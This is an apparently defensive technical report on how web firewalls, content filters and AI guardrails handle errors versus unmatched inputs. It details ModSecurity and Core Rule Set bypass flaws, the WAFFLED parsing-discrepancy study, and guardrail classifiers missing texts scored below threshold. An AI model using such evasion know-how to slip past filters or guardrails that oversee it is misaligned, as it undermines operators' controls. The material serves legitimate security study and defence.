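# Controls that block on errors but allow what no rule matches: web firewalls, content filters and AI guardrails

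## What a control does on an error and what it does when no rule matches

A filtering control is software that checks requests against a set of rules before they reach a system, and passes them on or refuses them. A web application firewall (WAF) does this for requests to a website, and a malware scanner does it for files and email attachments. A guardrail checks the text going into or out of a language model, often using a second model to classify the text. A policy engine evaluates written rules about who may do what and returns a decision to allow or deny. Some policy engines now check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through other software.

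A rule consists of a condition and an action. When the condition is true, a deny rule blocks the input and an allow rule permits it. A require rule blocks the input unless its condition is true. A rule matches if the control finds its condition true, and the result is a non-match if the control finds it false. An evaluation error occurs when the control cannot compute the condition, because the data it needs is missing or malformed or because a service it depends on does not respond.

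Each of these controls needs to define separately what it does on an error and what it does when no rule matches an input. People easily confuse the two because "fails closed" and "secure by default" sound like they mean the same thing.

### Two separate settings

When a control itself fails, it can either deny (fail closed) or allow (fail open). MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as a design in which an error puts the product into a less secure state than other available options. The entry attributes this design to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a list of common web security risks, added a category for such mistakes called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*).

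Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design record for a policy engine that checks the actions of AI agents, instead specifies that the engine denies an action when any unexpected error occurs during evaluation, such as a backend timeout or a rule pattern that does not compile. The engine also writes an audit entry with an error flag. No configuration option makes the engine fail open. Microsoft accepts that a mistake in the policy configuration will block legitimate actions until someone corrects it.

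The default action is a separate setting that determines what the control does when no rule matches, either default allow or default deny. Cisco's *Access control rule actions* describes the default action for a firewall as handling traffic that matches no rules, other than rules that only monitor.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate requirements, in its catalogue of security controls, for what happens when no rule matches and what happens on an error. *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* requires a system to refuse all traffic at the edge of a network except what someone has approved. SC-7(18), which Open Security Architecture lists under the name "Fail Secure", covers the failure of the boundary device itself. NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes both controls, but its baseline for moderate-impact systems includes only SC-7(5).

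Two settings with two values each give four combinations.

| | No rule matches: allow | No rule matches: deny |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error: allow | Only a deny rule that matches can block a request. | Requests that no rule permits stop, but a failed check lets requests through. |
| Evaluation error: deny | **A failed check blocks the request. Anything the rules do not describe passes.** | Only a request that a rule expressly permits gets through. |

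This report covers the combination in bold, deny on error and allow when no rule matches. Saying that a product fails closed places it in the lower row but doesn't identify its column, which depends on what it does when no rule matches. According to Microsoft's record, for example, a passing check means the engine evaluated the rules. That is useful assurance about errors, but it doesn't establish what the engine does when it evaluates every rule without error and none matches, or whether the rules ran on an accurate copy of the input.

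### The decision as a function

Take a control with deny rules r₁ to rₙ, each of which returns true, false or error for an input x. With deny on error and default allow, the decision is:

```
decision(x) = deny    if any rule returns true or any rule returns error
              allow   otherwise
```

"Otherwise" covers exactly one situation, the one in which every rule returned false. An allow decision is only as good as those false results.

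A parser usually decodes the request and splits it into fields before the rules test it. If the parser cannot decode something, it can raise an error, or it can continue and pass on an ordinary value such as an empty field. An empty field contains nothing forbidden, so every deny rule that looks for forbidden content returns false, and the control allows the request.

If the parser always carries on in this way and the rules never raise errors of their own, no rule ever returns error, and the function reduces to "deny if any rule returns true, otherwise allow". A control that fails open computes the same function, so switching the error setting from deny to allow would change no decisions.

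The harm an empty field causes depends on whether the rule blocks, allows or requires something. An allow rule also returns false when the field is empty, but under default deny the request is then refused. A require rule blocks whenever it returns false. Some policy languages therefore distinguish an error from the absence of a matching rule. XACML, for example, has four results: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate.

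Suppose a mail control has one deny rule, which blocks any message whose subject line contains the word "embargoed". Four messages arrive.

| Message | What the rule receives | Result of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and harmless | A subject without the word | False | Allow |
| Readable and forbidden | A subject with the word | True | Deny |
| Unreadable, and the parser raises an error | Nothing | Error | Deny |
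| Unreadable, and the parser treats the subject as empty | An empty subject | False | Allow |

The two unreadable messages can be identical, byte for byte. If the subject does contain the word, one version of the control stops the message and the other delivers it, only because their parsers handle failure differently. If the log records only rule results and decisions, the entry for the message whose subject was treated as empty looks just like the entry for the harmless message.

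Changing the error setting would not stop that message, because that setting applies only when the parser raises an error. Default deny would stop it, but with one deny rule and no allow rules, every other message would be stopped too. A more precise fix is to add a require rule that blocks a message unless the parser reports that it decoded the subject completely. This rule blocks the unreadable message and still lets the harmless one through.

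### Four ways a non-match can be wrong

A non-match is wrong when every rule returns false for an input that the rules exist to stop. The mail example shows the simplest way this happens, *an error converted to false*. The conversion can also happen outside the parser. A programmer may write a handler that catches every exception and returns false, or a comparison with a missing value may evaluate to false under the programming language's ordinary rules.

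*Partial reading* happens because inspection takes time and memory. Controls commonly have an inspection limit, which is a size, count or depth beyond which they stop reading. The rules may correctly return false for the part within the limit, but the control is wrong to apply that result to the rest of the input, which no rule has tested.

A control can also parse an entire input and still interpret it differently from the system behind it. This is a parsing discrepancy, and it means the rules test one version of the request while the application acts on another. MITRE's *CWE-436: Interpretation Conflict* (2006) defines the general weakness as one product handling inputs or steps differently from a second product, and so acting on a wrong assumption about the second product's state. According to the same entry, the weakness generally occurs in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and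 other intermediaries that act on traffic based on how the client or server is expected to behave.

Guardrails can also miss a harmful text because of *a score below the threshold*. A classifier gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the deny rule is true when the score reaches a threshold t. If a harmful text scores just under t, the rule evaluates to false without an error. The rule is applied correctly, but the classifier's estimate is wrong. Lowering t catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones, so no setting of t removes the problem.

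None of these four cases raises an error, but the control could detect two of them by itself. A swallowed exception and a parser reaching its limit both happen inside the control's own code, so a developer can make the code report them. With a parsing discrepancy, the control and the system behind it both read the request successfully, so finding the discrepancy requires comparing the two. Finding a score that is too low requires labelled examples.

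A missing rule is a separate problem. If no one wrote a rule for some kind of forbidden input, every existing rule can read the input correctly and correctly return false. MITRE's *CWE-184* describes this weakness as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs and notes that such lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. It advises using them only to detect suspicious activity, alongside other mechanisms that identify good input. The two problems can occur together, since a list may omit a character that has a special meaning in only one of the programs that might receive it.

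### Origins in access control and network monitoring

The case against default allow is much older than web firewalls. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The mechanism denies access by default and identifies the conditions for permitting it.

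They argue that a flaw in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people soon detect, whereas a flaw in a mechanism that excludes tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Elsewhere in the same list, they explain that normal use does not usually include attempts at improper access, so it does not trigger the flaw.

The principle's name probably adds to the confusion between the two settings. "Fail-safe defaults" is advice about the default action, but the word "fail" suggests a malfunction, and MITRE's entry on failing open cites the 1975 paper among its references. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* recounts that R. E. Smith's 2012 revision of the principles renamed this one "Deny by default". The reasoning behind the principle applies to both settings. Microsoft defends denial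 on error in nearly the same terms, because a wrongful denial is immediately visible while an error that fails open is silent. When a control that allows by default wrongly finds no matching rule, that mistake is also silent, and a policy on errors does not cover it.

The study of parsing discrepancies goes back to network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for patterns of suspicious activity. In *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham identified two basic problems with passive systems. Network traffic does not contain enough information to establish what is happening on the machines that receive it, so a working monitor can misread it. A passive monitor is also inherently "fail-open", because the network keeps running when the monitor goes down. Fixing the second problem would not fix the first. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular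 products on the market, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack in the study.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, describe a remedy, a "traffic normalizer" that sits directly in the path of incoming traffic. It removes potential ambiguities before the monitor sees the traffic, so the monitor and the receiving machine are less likely to interpret it differently. Normalisation means rewriting an input into one standard form, or rejecting it, before any rule runs. Their prototype handled 100,000 packets a second in memory-to-memory copies, which suggested to them that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a fast link of the day. However, rewriting traffic can change what it means to the two ends of the connection, and the normaliser itself becomes a target for attack.

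### Why designers keep default allow

Content filters have made limited use of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice to deny whatever no rule permits. The advice concerned access to stored objects, where an owner can list the people who may read a file. Nobody can list in advance all the legitimate comments, search queries or chatbot questions that the public may send. The manual of ModSecurity, an open-source web firewall engine, describes a "positive security model" that accepts only requests known to be valid. The model requires knowledge of the application, and the manual recommends it for applications with heavy use and rare updates. On a site that changes every week, someone would have to keep revising the list.

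Wrongful blocks also cause harm. The Core Rule Set's *False Positives and Tuning*, part of the documentation for a free collection of web firewall rules, warns that blocking legitimate transactions can create pressure to disable the rules altogether. It also describes a user whose password resembles a system path. Without tuning, the rules would raise a false alarm at every login and write the password into the error log in plain text.

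Suppose a site receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Even if its list of permitted requests refuses only one harmless request in a thousand, the site will turn away about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, ten for every hostile request it receives.

Massacci questions the assumption that refusal is safe. In his reading, Saltzer and Schroeder could treat denied access as a safe state because they took the purpose of a system to be the use of information, so a user whose request fails has the same information as before. That reasoning does not carry over to software that controls physical objects. He cites a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, whose controllers lost their network connection during an attack and rebooted repeatedly to restore it until the heating shut down. The objection is strong where the refused request would have prevented harm. It is weaker for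 a web form or a chatbot, where a refusal usually causes inconvenience or lost business, though blocking on error can also cause an outage when the fault affects every request.

A designer might have good reason to deny on error and still allow on non-match. In a working control, errors should be rare and each one points to something that needs repair, so refusing them does little harm. Non-matches make up nearly all the traffic, and nearly all of them are harmless. The arrangement is reasonable as long as the control treats inputs it could not read as errors. If it counts them as non-matches, it allows them as it would ordinary traffic.

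## ModSecurity and the OWASP Core Rule Set

ModSecurity runs inside a web server such as Apache or Nginx and inspects each request before the application receives it. It is an engine that applies rules, and a site has to supply most of them. A common source is the Core Rule Set, written by a team at OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Versions 2 and 3 of ModSecurity are both in use, and a separate engine, Coraza, can run the same rules.

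The Core Rule Set looks for signs of attack, and ModSecurity allows any request that shows none. A handful of rules in a configuration file determine what the firewall does on an error, and a site can edit those rules or leave them out.

### From request to decision

The engine runs phase 1 rules once a request's headers have arrived, and phase 2 rules once the body has arrived too. It selects a parser for the body based on the Content-Type header, in which the sender names the body's format. ModSecurity's recommended configuration has one rule that switches on the XML parser and another that switches on the JSON parser.

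The parser splits the body into variables. The most important is a collection called ARGS, which holds the request's parameters and their values. Most rules test these variables, not the raw body.

A match in the Core Rule Set usually adds points to a score, and a rule at the end of phase 2 makes the blocking decision:

```
score(x)    = total points of all the rules that match x
decision(x) = deny    if score(x) reaches the threshold
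              allow   otherwise
```

A rule adds no points to a request's score if it tests an empty variable or stops with an error. A request that the rules could not test therefore gets the same score as a harmless one, so any denial on error has to come from a mechanism other than the score.

### The rule that refuses unreadable bodies

When ModSecurity fails to parse a request body, the engine sets the variable REQBODY_ERROR to 1 and continues processing. Rule 200002 in the recommended configuration then denies the request if the variable is not zero, so failing closed on parse errors depends on a deny rule.

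ModSecurity's *Adjust two REQBODY_ERROR descriptions*, a revision to the manual, explains why every site needs such a rule at the start of phase 2. The application's parser may be more tolerant than ModSecurity's and may succeed where ModSecurity's failed. The application would then act on content that no rule had tested. A site that blocks attacks should reject the request, and a site that only monitors should raise a high-severity alert.

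During the review of *v2* (2025), a proposed change to version 2 of the engine, the contributor hnakamur noted that no rule in version 4.22.0 of the Core Rule Set checks REQBODY_ERROR. One of the maintainers suggested raising this with the rule set's developers. Until they add a check, a site that loads the Core Rule Set without rule 200002 or an equivalent will pass unparsed bodies to the application.

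The recommended configuration contains several other rules that turn a problem inside the engine into a refusal:

| Rule | Blocks when |
|---|---|
| 200002 | The parser reported an error. |
| 200003 | A multipart body failed strict validation. |
| 200004 | The multipart parser reported a possible unmatched boundary between parts. |
| 200005 | The engine flagged an internal error, such as a pattern that exceeded its matching limit. |
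| 200007 | The request has 1,000 or more arguments. |

Multipart is the format that browsers use for forms with file uploads. Its body consists of several parts, each with its own headers.

Rule 200007 accompanies a separate setting that stops the engine from processing more than 1,000 arguments. According to ModSecurity's *Reference Manual (v3.x)* (2022), an attacker could evade detection beyond that limit unless a rule refused the request. When the developers fixed two body-parsing flaws in versions 2.9.6 and 3.0.8, they made the engine set the strict-validation variable in more cases. LevelBlue, a security company, advised users to make sure they had rule 200003 or an equivalent, because the updated engine only sets the variable, and a rule has to act on it.

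Rule 200005 deals with patterns that take too long to match. Many rules use regular expressions, and some can need an enormous number of steps on certain inputs, so the engine stops at a limit. OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released* (2026) describes such a flaw in 12 rules that detect operating-system commands. The rules shared an ambiguous fragment, and a single request could push the matching past its limit. The operator then returned an error, so the rule did not evaluate and the content went uninspected. The team rewrote the fragment. Coraza was not vulnerable because its pattern library does not backtrack.

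Rule 200005 should stop such a request, but it can act only on errors that the engine reports. Varnish Software's *ChangeLog* (2026) records that on 1 October the company updated its bundled copy of ModSecurity from version 3.0.15 to 3.0.17. The update addressed upstream flaws including "PCRE2 match-limit errors treated as no-match", where the engine handled an error from PCRE2, its pattern library, as if the pattern had not matched.

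Rule 200005 can also block legitimate requests. A support article from Liferay, a maker of web portal software, describes a site where a user could not log in after someone enabled ModSecurity. The log showed that rule 200005 had denied access because a pattern had exceeded its limit.

### Disabled body access in 2021

In 2021, OWASP CRS's *Disabling Request Body Access in ModSecurity 3 Leads to Complete Bypass* reported that version 3 silently skipped every phase 2 rule, even those that test only headers, on sites that had switched off access to request bodies. Some administrators use that setting when they have severe performance problems, but they gained little speed because version 3 still loaded the body into memory.

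About 80% of the rules in version 3.3 of the Core Rule Set ran in phase 2, as did over 99% of those in a commercial rule set from Trustwave, which then maintained ModSecurity. Rule 200002 also runs in phase 2. The Core Rule Set's blocking decision came at the end of that phase, so a request that a phase 1 rule had already identified as an attack went through anyway.

Relatively few sites were exposed, because only an administrator could change the setting. The simplest fix was to turn body access back on. Sites could also return to version 2, which did not have the flaw, or move their own rules to phase 1.

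The Core Rule Set team added an optional blocking decision at the end of phase 1 and moved several dozen header rules there. It had planned to publish this as version 3.3.1, but after a release candidate it held the change back for the next major release. Some sites switch the engine off for part of their address space in a way that takes effect only from phase 2, and their logs would suddenly have filled with unfamiliar false alarms. Testing also revealed a bug in the module connecting ModSecurity to Nginx, which let a request continue after a phase 1 rule had blocked it. Developers fixed that bug in the code. ModSecurity's developers had confirmed that they would fix the skipped rules but had given no date when the team published its findings.

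### Size limits and partial inspection

ModSecurity has two size limits for inspecting request bodies. The recommended configuration sets the limit for the whole body at 12.5 MB and the limit that excludes the contents of uploaded files at 128 KB. In a February 2026 article, ModSecurity's maintainers explained how the two interact. The engine checks the total size first. JSON, XML and ordinary form data contain no uploaded files, so in practice the smaller limit is the one that matters for them. In a multipart request, the headers of each part and the values of ordinary form fields count towards the smaller limit, but file contents and the boundary lines between parts do not. In one of the maintainers' examples, uploading a 103-byte file produced a 325-byte request, of which only the 118 bytes describing the file counted towards the smaller limit.

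ModSecurity's SecRequestBodyLimitAction setting controls what happens to a request body that is too large. Under Reject, the default, the engine refuses the request. Under ProcessPartial, it inspects the body only up to the limit, and if no rule matches in that part, the application receives the whole body. AWS's firewall also lets users choose how to handle oversized bodies.

The maintainers demonstrated this with very low limits and a deny rule that looked for one word in uploaded files. The rule matched only when the file containing the word fell within the limit. The engine logged a warning that the body exceeded the limit whether or not the rule matched, so an administrator can at least find out how often the engine reads only part of a request.

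ProcessPartial exists mainly for monitoring. A site trying out ModSecurity usually wants to observe traffic without disrupting it, and rejecting large requests would defeat that purpose. The documentation describes inspecting only the first part of a large request as "not ideal from a possible evasion issue perspective" but says it may be acceptable in certain circumstances.

The recommended configuration file specifies Reject, but it also starts the engine in detection-only mode, in which the engine automatically switches to ProcessPartial. An administrator who reads only the file could therefore misunderstand what the engine is doing. Even in detection-only mode, a request that exceeds the 128 KB limit still receives an error, and sites currently have no way to avoid this.

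For responses, the recommended configuration sets ProcessPartial outright, with a limit of 512 KB. A comment in the file calls this "somewhat less secure" but harmless to legitimate pages.

ModSecurity's developers have been discussing whether to change the request settings. Cutting off a JSON or XML body at the limit can leave it malformed, which causes a parse error. Under hnakamur's proposal, the parsers would accept a truncated body, and the engine would pass the request on if the part it had read was valid. This is closer to how the documentation describes ProcessPartial. However, rule 200002 now refuses such a request when truncation causes a parse error, a safeguard that some sites may not know they have. Under the proposal, the engine would record a non-match and allow the request.

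A second proposal would add a separate action setting for the 128 KB limit, so that sites could choose partial processing there too. It is difficult to decide where to stop in a multipart body. For instance, a request with 1,500 small files could exceed 128 KB through the file descriptions alone. The contributor suggested processing only the parts the engine finishes reading before it reaches either limit. The proposal to change version 2 was still open in April 2026.

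### Content types without a parser

If no parser is active for a body's format, the engine never tries to parse the body, so no parse error occurs. ARGS receives nothing from the body, and the rules that test ARGS return false.

The Core Rule Set defends against this with a list of permitted content types. It blocks any request whose body has a type not on the list, so it denies content types by default. This closes the gap only if the engine can parse every type on the list, and until October 2024 it could not.

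OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.8.0 and 3.3.7 released* (2024) explains that the default list of allowed content types included one multipart type that no free and open-source engine could process. It also included two JSON types, used for event messages, that the engines did not process by default. The rule set let these requests in, but most of its rules had nothing meaningful to inspect. The team removed all three types from the list. The official container images already handled the JSON types correctly, so they had only the multipart problem.

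Whether the list protects a site now depends on what that site has added to it. The list is part of the Core Rule Set, but the rules that activate parsers are in the engine's configuration, so an administrator who adds a type to the list must separately make sure that a parser handles it. The recommended configuration includes a sample rule for additional JSON types, 200006, but leaves it switched off. Rules can also force version 2 to copy an unparsed body into a variable and search that, but a maintainer commenting on hnakamur's proposal noted that version 3 has a known bug in this feature.

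The list also relies on the firewall and the application reading the same Content-Type header. According to OWASP CRS's *CVE-2023-38199 multiple Content-Type headers* (2023), version 3.3.4 did not detect requests that contained the header more than once. On some platforms, the firewall could then interpret the body as one type and the application interpret it as another. The team's reference platform was unaffected because Apache merges repeated headers before ModSecurity receives them. Version 3.3.5 fixed the problem.

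### Bodies that parse without an error

Even when a body is permitted and its parser is active, the rules can receive it in the wrong form. *About CVE-2026-52747 and 2026-52761* (Hegedus, 2026) describes a flaw in version 3's multipart parser, which silently removed line breaks from ordinary form fields. (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.) The rules tested the value without line breaks, but the application received the original. The strict-validation variables remained clear, so rule 200003 did not trigger. *CVE-2026-52747 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the fault to the parser overwriting bytes it had held in reserve. Version 3.0.16 fixed the flaw.

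This is a parsing discrepancy, the kind of fault that researchers looked for in ModSecurity and four other firewalls in 2025. ModSecurity's maintainers rated this one 8.6 out of 10 for severity. The security team at Debian, a Linux distribution, called it a minor issue in Debian's *CVE-2026-52747*, noted "WAF-rule bypass only", and postponed the fix for two older releases. Debian's view makes sense if the application is secure by itself, because the firewall is then only a second layer. But many sites use a firewall to cover weaknesses they have not yet fixed, and a bypassed rule can expose those applications directly.

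Parsing can also succeed while the rules check only part of the result. An XML document holds data in the text of its elements and in their attributes. In July 2026 the OWASP CRS team disclosed that about 159 rules in nine files tested only the text. The gap existed at all four of the rule set's strictness levels. The rules against attacks on Java already covered attributes, so the engine could inspect them, but the other rules were not written to do so.

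Version 4.28.0 always inspects attributes. In the two long-term support releases, the team added a switch so that operators could introduce the change gradually. The switch is on by default, and turning it off restores the gap.

### CVE-2026-21876

OWASP CRS (2026) disclosed the flaw with the highest severity score here, 9.3, on 6 January 2026. It was in a rule that did inspect the right data. Each part of a multipart request can name its own character set, the scheme that translates bytes into letters. A filter can miss an attack written in an unexpected character set that the application later decodes. Rule 922110 therefore permits four character sets, including UTF-8, and blocks any request that names another. In this report's terms it is a require rule, and the rule set enables it by default.

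The rule consisted of two linked conditions. The first went through the headers of all the parts, found each content type and copied it into a temporary variable. The second compared that variable with the permitted list. ModSecurity completes the first condition for every part before it runs the second, and it runs the second only once. Each part's value overwrote the one before it, so the comparison used only the last. For a request whose parts name the character sets c₁ to cₙ:

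```
before the fix:   deny if cₙ is not permitted
after the fix:    deny if any of c₁, ..., cₙ is not permitted
```

The two versions give the same answer when there is only one part, so a test with one part would have passed. That may help explain why nobody noticed the bug for years.

No error occurred. The parser could read the body correctly, both conditions ran to completion, and the comparison returned the correct result for the last part, so REQBODY_ERROR did not change and no error setting would have made a difference. The engine behaved as documented. The mistake was in the rule's logic, so it affected ModSecurity 2, ModSecurity 3 and Coraza.

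The repaired version stores each content type in its own numbered variable and then checks them all. The team considered simpler fixes, but ModSecurity's built-in variable for the most recent match also keeps only the last value. Storing the values by part name would have failed because two parts can have the same name. A single, more elaborate pattern would have needed features that some supported engines lack.

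The flaw affected the 3.3 series before version 3.3.8 and versions 4.0.0 to 4.21.0, but OSV's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every release before 3.3.8 as affected. An outside researcher reported the problem on 2 January. Two developers wrote and tested a fix over the next three days, and on 6 January the team released versions 4.22.0 and 3.3.8 together with the advisory. They also wrote 30 tests, which place a forbidden character set at the beginning, middle and end of a request, repeat part names, and use up to 15 parts. A review of the other rules found none with the same fault, and the team began adding a check for the pattern to the tool that examines new rules.

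Unlike Debian with the line-break flaw, the team scored this one as critical even though an attacker would also need a vulnerability in the application. It reasoned that a firewall is itself a security boundary, and that bypassing it took little effort and no account on the site.

The team had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but this is limited reassurance because a request that got past the rule would not have triggered its alert. The advisory recommends that users search their logs for suspicious multipart requests. Under the recommended configuration, however, the audit log records only requests that a rule has marked or that ended in certain error codes, so it would omit a request that matched no rule and that the application answered normally.

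## The 2025 WAFFLED tests of five web firewalls

The line-break flaw in ModSecurity's multipart parser was a single parsing discrepancy in one firewall. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) used automated testing to search for many such discrepancies in ModSecurity and four cloud services: AWS WAF, Cloudflare WAF, Google Cloud Armor and Microsoft's Azure WAF. They presented the study at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) in December 2025, but their list of tested products dates from July 2024.

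Older ways of getting past a web firewall usually disguise the attack, for instance by encoding it, and vendors have added defences against most of them. In this study, the researchers left the attack undisguised and changed the structure of the request around it.

### Design of the experiment

The researchers adapted an existing fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs. It generated web requests from grammars based on the published standards for multipart, XML and JSON bodies. Each request contained a simple, familiar attack text, such as an SQL injection, an attempt to pass database commands to an application through an input field. The fuzzer then altered other parts of the request but left the attack text unchanged.

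Preliminary tests had confirmed that every firewall's standard rules blocked these texts, so if a firewall later let one through, the cause could not be a missing rule.

Each firewall forwarded allowed requests to a set of very small applications built with popular web frameworks, which are software libraries that handle routine work such as parsing request bodies. The paper gives the number of frameworks as six in one place but lists seven elsewhere, including Express, Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot. Where a framework had no parser for a format, the researchers added a widely used one. Each application stored its parser's output, and a script checked whether the attack text was still in it.

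| What the firewall did | What the application's parser did | Counted as a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the request | Received nothing | No |
| Allowed the request | Failed, or lost the attack text | No |
| Allowed the request | Recovered the attack text | Yes |

The fuzzer ran for several hours and sent 373,670 requests. The researchers kept all five firewalls on their default settings to reflect a typical installation.

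### Results

The tests produced 1,207 unique bypasses, which the researchers sorted into 24 classes.

| Format | Unique bypasses | Classes | Firewalls that support the format, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipart | 351 | 12 | All five |
| XML | 299 | 7 | Cloudflare, ModSecurity |
| JSON | 557 | 5 | All five |

The researchers defined a unique bypass as one that used the fewest changes that still worked. If a request contained two changes and one alone was enough, they counted only the version with that change.

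The ratio of 1,207 to 373,670, about 0.3%, is not a failure rate, because the first number leaves out duplicates and the second includes every request sent. One weakness in a firewall can also appear several times in the 1,207, because the researchers counted pairs of a firewall and a framework, and several frameworks may be able to read the same request. The 24 classes probably give a better idea of how many different weaknesses there were. Broadly, they involve unusual declarations of the body's format, irregular separators, invalid characters in names, and data outside its expected position. Every framework and every added parser recovered the attack text in at least one case.

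WAFFLED tested five firewalls and found ways past all but AWS WAF, although the paper is inconsistent about this. Its abstract reports bypasses "across 5 well-known WAFs" and names AWS WAF as one of them. But the table of tested firewalls has "No" for AWS WAF in the "Bypassed" column, and a later passage mentions the lack of successful bypasses against it. The paper also lists responses from only the other four vendors.

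Akhavani and colleagues treat the AWS result as evidence that following the parsing standards works. That is plausible, but they did not investigate why AWS did better. A firewall could get the same result by searching the raw request body as well as the parsed fields, or by blocking any request whose body it cannot parse.

The researchers also checked how often real sites accept these formats. They started with the password-reset pages of 100 popular websites and excluded about half, for reasons such as language or a CAPTCHA. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites sent ordinary form data, about a quarter sent JSON, and only two used multipart. When the researchers converted the ordinary form requests to multipart, more than 90% of the sites responded as before. No request in this part of the study contained an attack.

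That percentage comes from a few dozen sites and one kind of page, so it is a rough indication. It suggests that a site can be exposed through a format its own pages never send. Such a site could add a require rule that blocks any request body in a format it doesn't use.

### Requests that the firewalls could not parse

The WAFFLED finding most relevant to default allow is that most firewalls let malformed requests through because they cannot parse them. The researchers did not count a request as a bypass just because it got past the firewall. If they had, more than 50% of the mutated requests could have qualified.

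For these requests, a parse failure had the same effect as a non-match.

WAFFLED gives no exact number for this group and does not break it down by firewall. The remark also describes default settings, and a single rule can change the outcome. For example, ModSecurity refuses request bodies it fails to parse if rule 200002 is active. WAFFLED specifies the rule set and strictness level used with ModSecurity but does not mention that rule.

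Azure's documented behaviour is stricter than the remark suggests. Microsoft says that in prevention mode the firewall blocks any request whose body it fails to parse. Customers cannot disable this check separately, though it does not apply if they turn off body inspection. If Azure already worked this way during the tests, its parser must have reported no failure on the bodies of the requests that got through. In detection mode, the default for the managed rules, the firewall only logs the failure.

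The stricter definition of a bypass makes the 1,207 cases more convincing, because in each one a widely used parser recovered the attack text. It also excludes most requests that the firewalls could not read but let through. The researchers argue that frameworks often reject such requests and that reporting them would obscure findings vendors can act on.

This exclusion is reasonable for a site that uses one of the tested parsers. But the paper notes that some frameworks have no multipart parser and that developers often write their own, which may accept malformed bodies. The researchers did not test any of these parsers, so some of the excluded requests could be real bypasses on a site that uses one.

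The definition of a bypass is broad in one respect. The paper states that every bypass it counted enables the attack to run, but the test applications only parsed and stored the text. An attack also needs a vulnerability in the application, so the count measures only how often the firewalls failed to filter out the text.

Akhavani and colleagues attribute the 1,207 bypasses mainly to firewalls parsing requests incorrectly or skipping parsing because the input is too complex. They do not say how many bypasses had each cause. Blocking on errors would help only when the firewall skips parsing and reports that it did.

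### A normaliser in front of the firewall

As a fix, the researchers propose HTTP-Normalizer, a program that receives each request before the firewall does. It reads multipart bodies with a strict parser generated from the grammar in the standards. It rejects the request if a necessary part of the body is malformed or uses a feature that the standards have deprecated.

Otherwise it stores the content in a data structure that can hold only the necessary parts of a multipart body. It then writes a new body from that structure, with standard spacing and capitalisation, and forwards it. Because the structure cannot hold anything else, the new body leaves out optional and outdated elements and is always well formed.

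```
result(x) = reject           if the strict parser cannot read x
            decision(N(x))   otherwise
```

Here N(x) is the rewritten body and "decision" is the firewall's usual function. If the firewall allows the request, the application also receives N(x), not x. The firewall and the application can still interpret N(x) differently, but they now need to interpret only simple, regular bodies the same way, which is much easier than doing so for every body a sender might construct.

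The normaliser applies default deny to a request's structure and leaves its content to the firewall. The standards already define a valid multipart body, so this avoids the usual objection to default deny, that nobody can list every legitimate comment or search query in advance.

The researchers first confirmed that the prototype accepted valid bodies from the test suites of three software projects. They then gave it 63 bypasses sampled from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 (87%) and normalised the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. A strict parser that denied on error would have stopped the 55 without normalising them.

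The abstract describes the tool as effective against "all bypass attempts presented in this work", which goes further than this test of 18% of the multipart bypasses. The prototype does not handle XML or JSON, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses. The researchers suggest that the method would extend to other formats. They expect little slowdown if vendors build its rules into their firewalls, but they report no speed measurements.

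They also chose not to fuzz the normaliser, partly because, they argued, the firewall would block any request that got past it, since that request would not be among the bypasses already found. This assumes that the original search found every bypass, and it overlooks that the normaliser produces requests that are new to the firewall. Fuzzing the normaliser and a firewall together would have been a stronger test.

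### Earlier normalisers and the cost to legitimate clients

Handley and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for network monitors in 2001, while other researchers were developing a similar device called a protocol scrubber. Handley's group distinguished between ambiguities that a better monitor could resolve and those it could not. If a monitor lacks support for part of a protocol, its developers can add it. But operating systems sometimes treat the same irregular packets differently, and then the monitor needs information about which system will receive them, which better analysis cannot provide.

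A cloud firewall has a similar problem because its customers use many frameworks. An interpretation of a request that is correct for one framework can be wrong for another.

Handley and colleagues considered several alternatives to normalisation. Running the monitor on every receiving machine would remove the ambiguity, but a site could no longer watch all its traffic from a few points. A database of how each machine behaves would be difficult to build and use. A monitor could also analyse every possible interpretation separately, which works if there are only a few. But if each of n packets has two possible readings, the monitor may have to follow as many as 2ⁿ versions, and an attacker can keep sending ambiguous packets until the monitor runs out of resources.

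LevelBlue's *External Web Application Protection* calls the web version of the problem "impedance mismatch" and attributes it to vague standards and to firewalls or applications that don't follow them.

Normalisation can interfere with legitimate traffic. The 2001 design was meant to repair irregular traffic while preserving the meaning of well-behaved connections as far as possible. Its developers identified more than 70 possible normalisations, some of which alter legal packets. For example, each packet has a limit on how many network hops it can make, and a monitor may be unable to determine whether a packet with a low limit will arrive. Raising the limit removes the uncertainty but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low limits. The researchers left such choices to each site.

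They also noted that real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless traffic. A normaliser sits in the path of the traffic, so it can fail closed when it runs short of memory, which a passive monitor cannot do. An attacker might then overload it to make it cut off legitimate connections.

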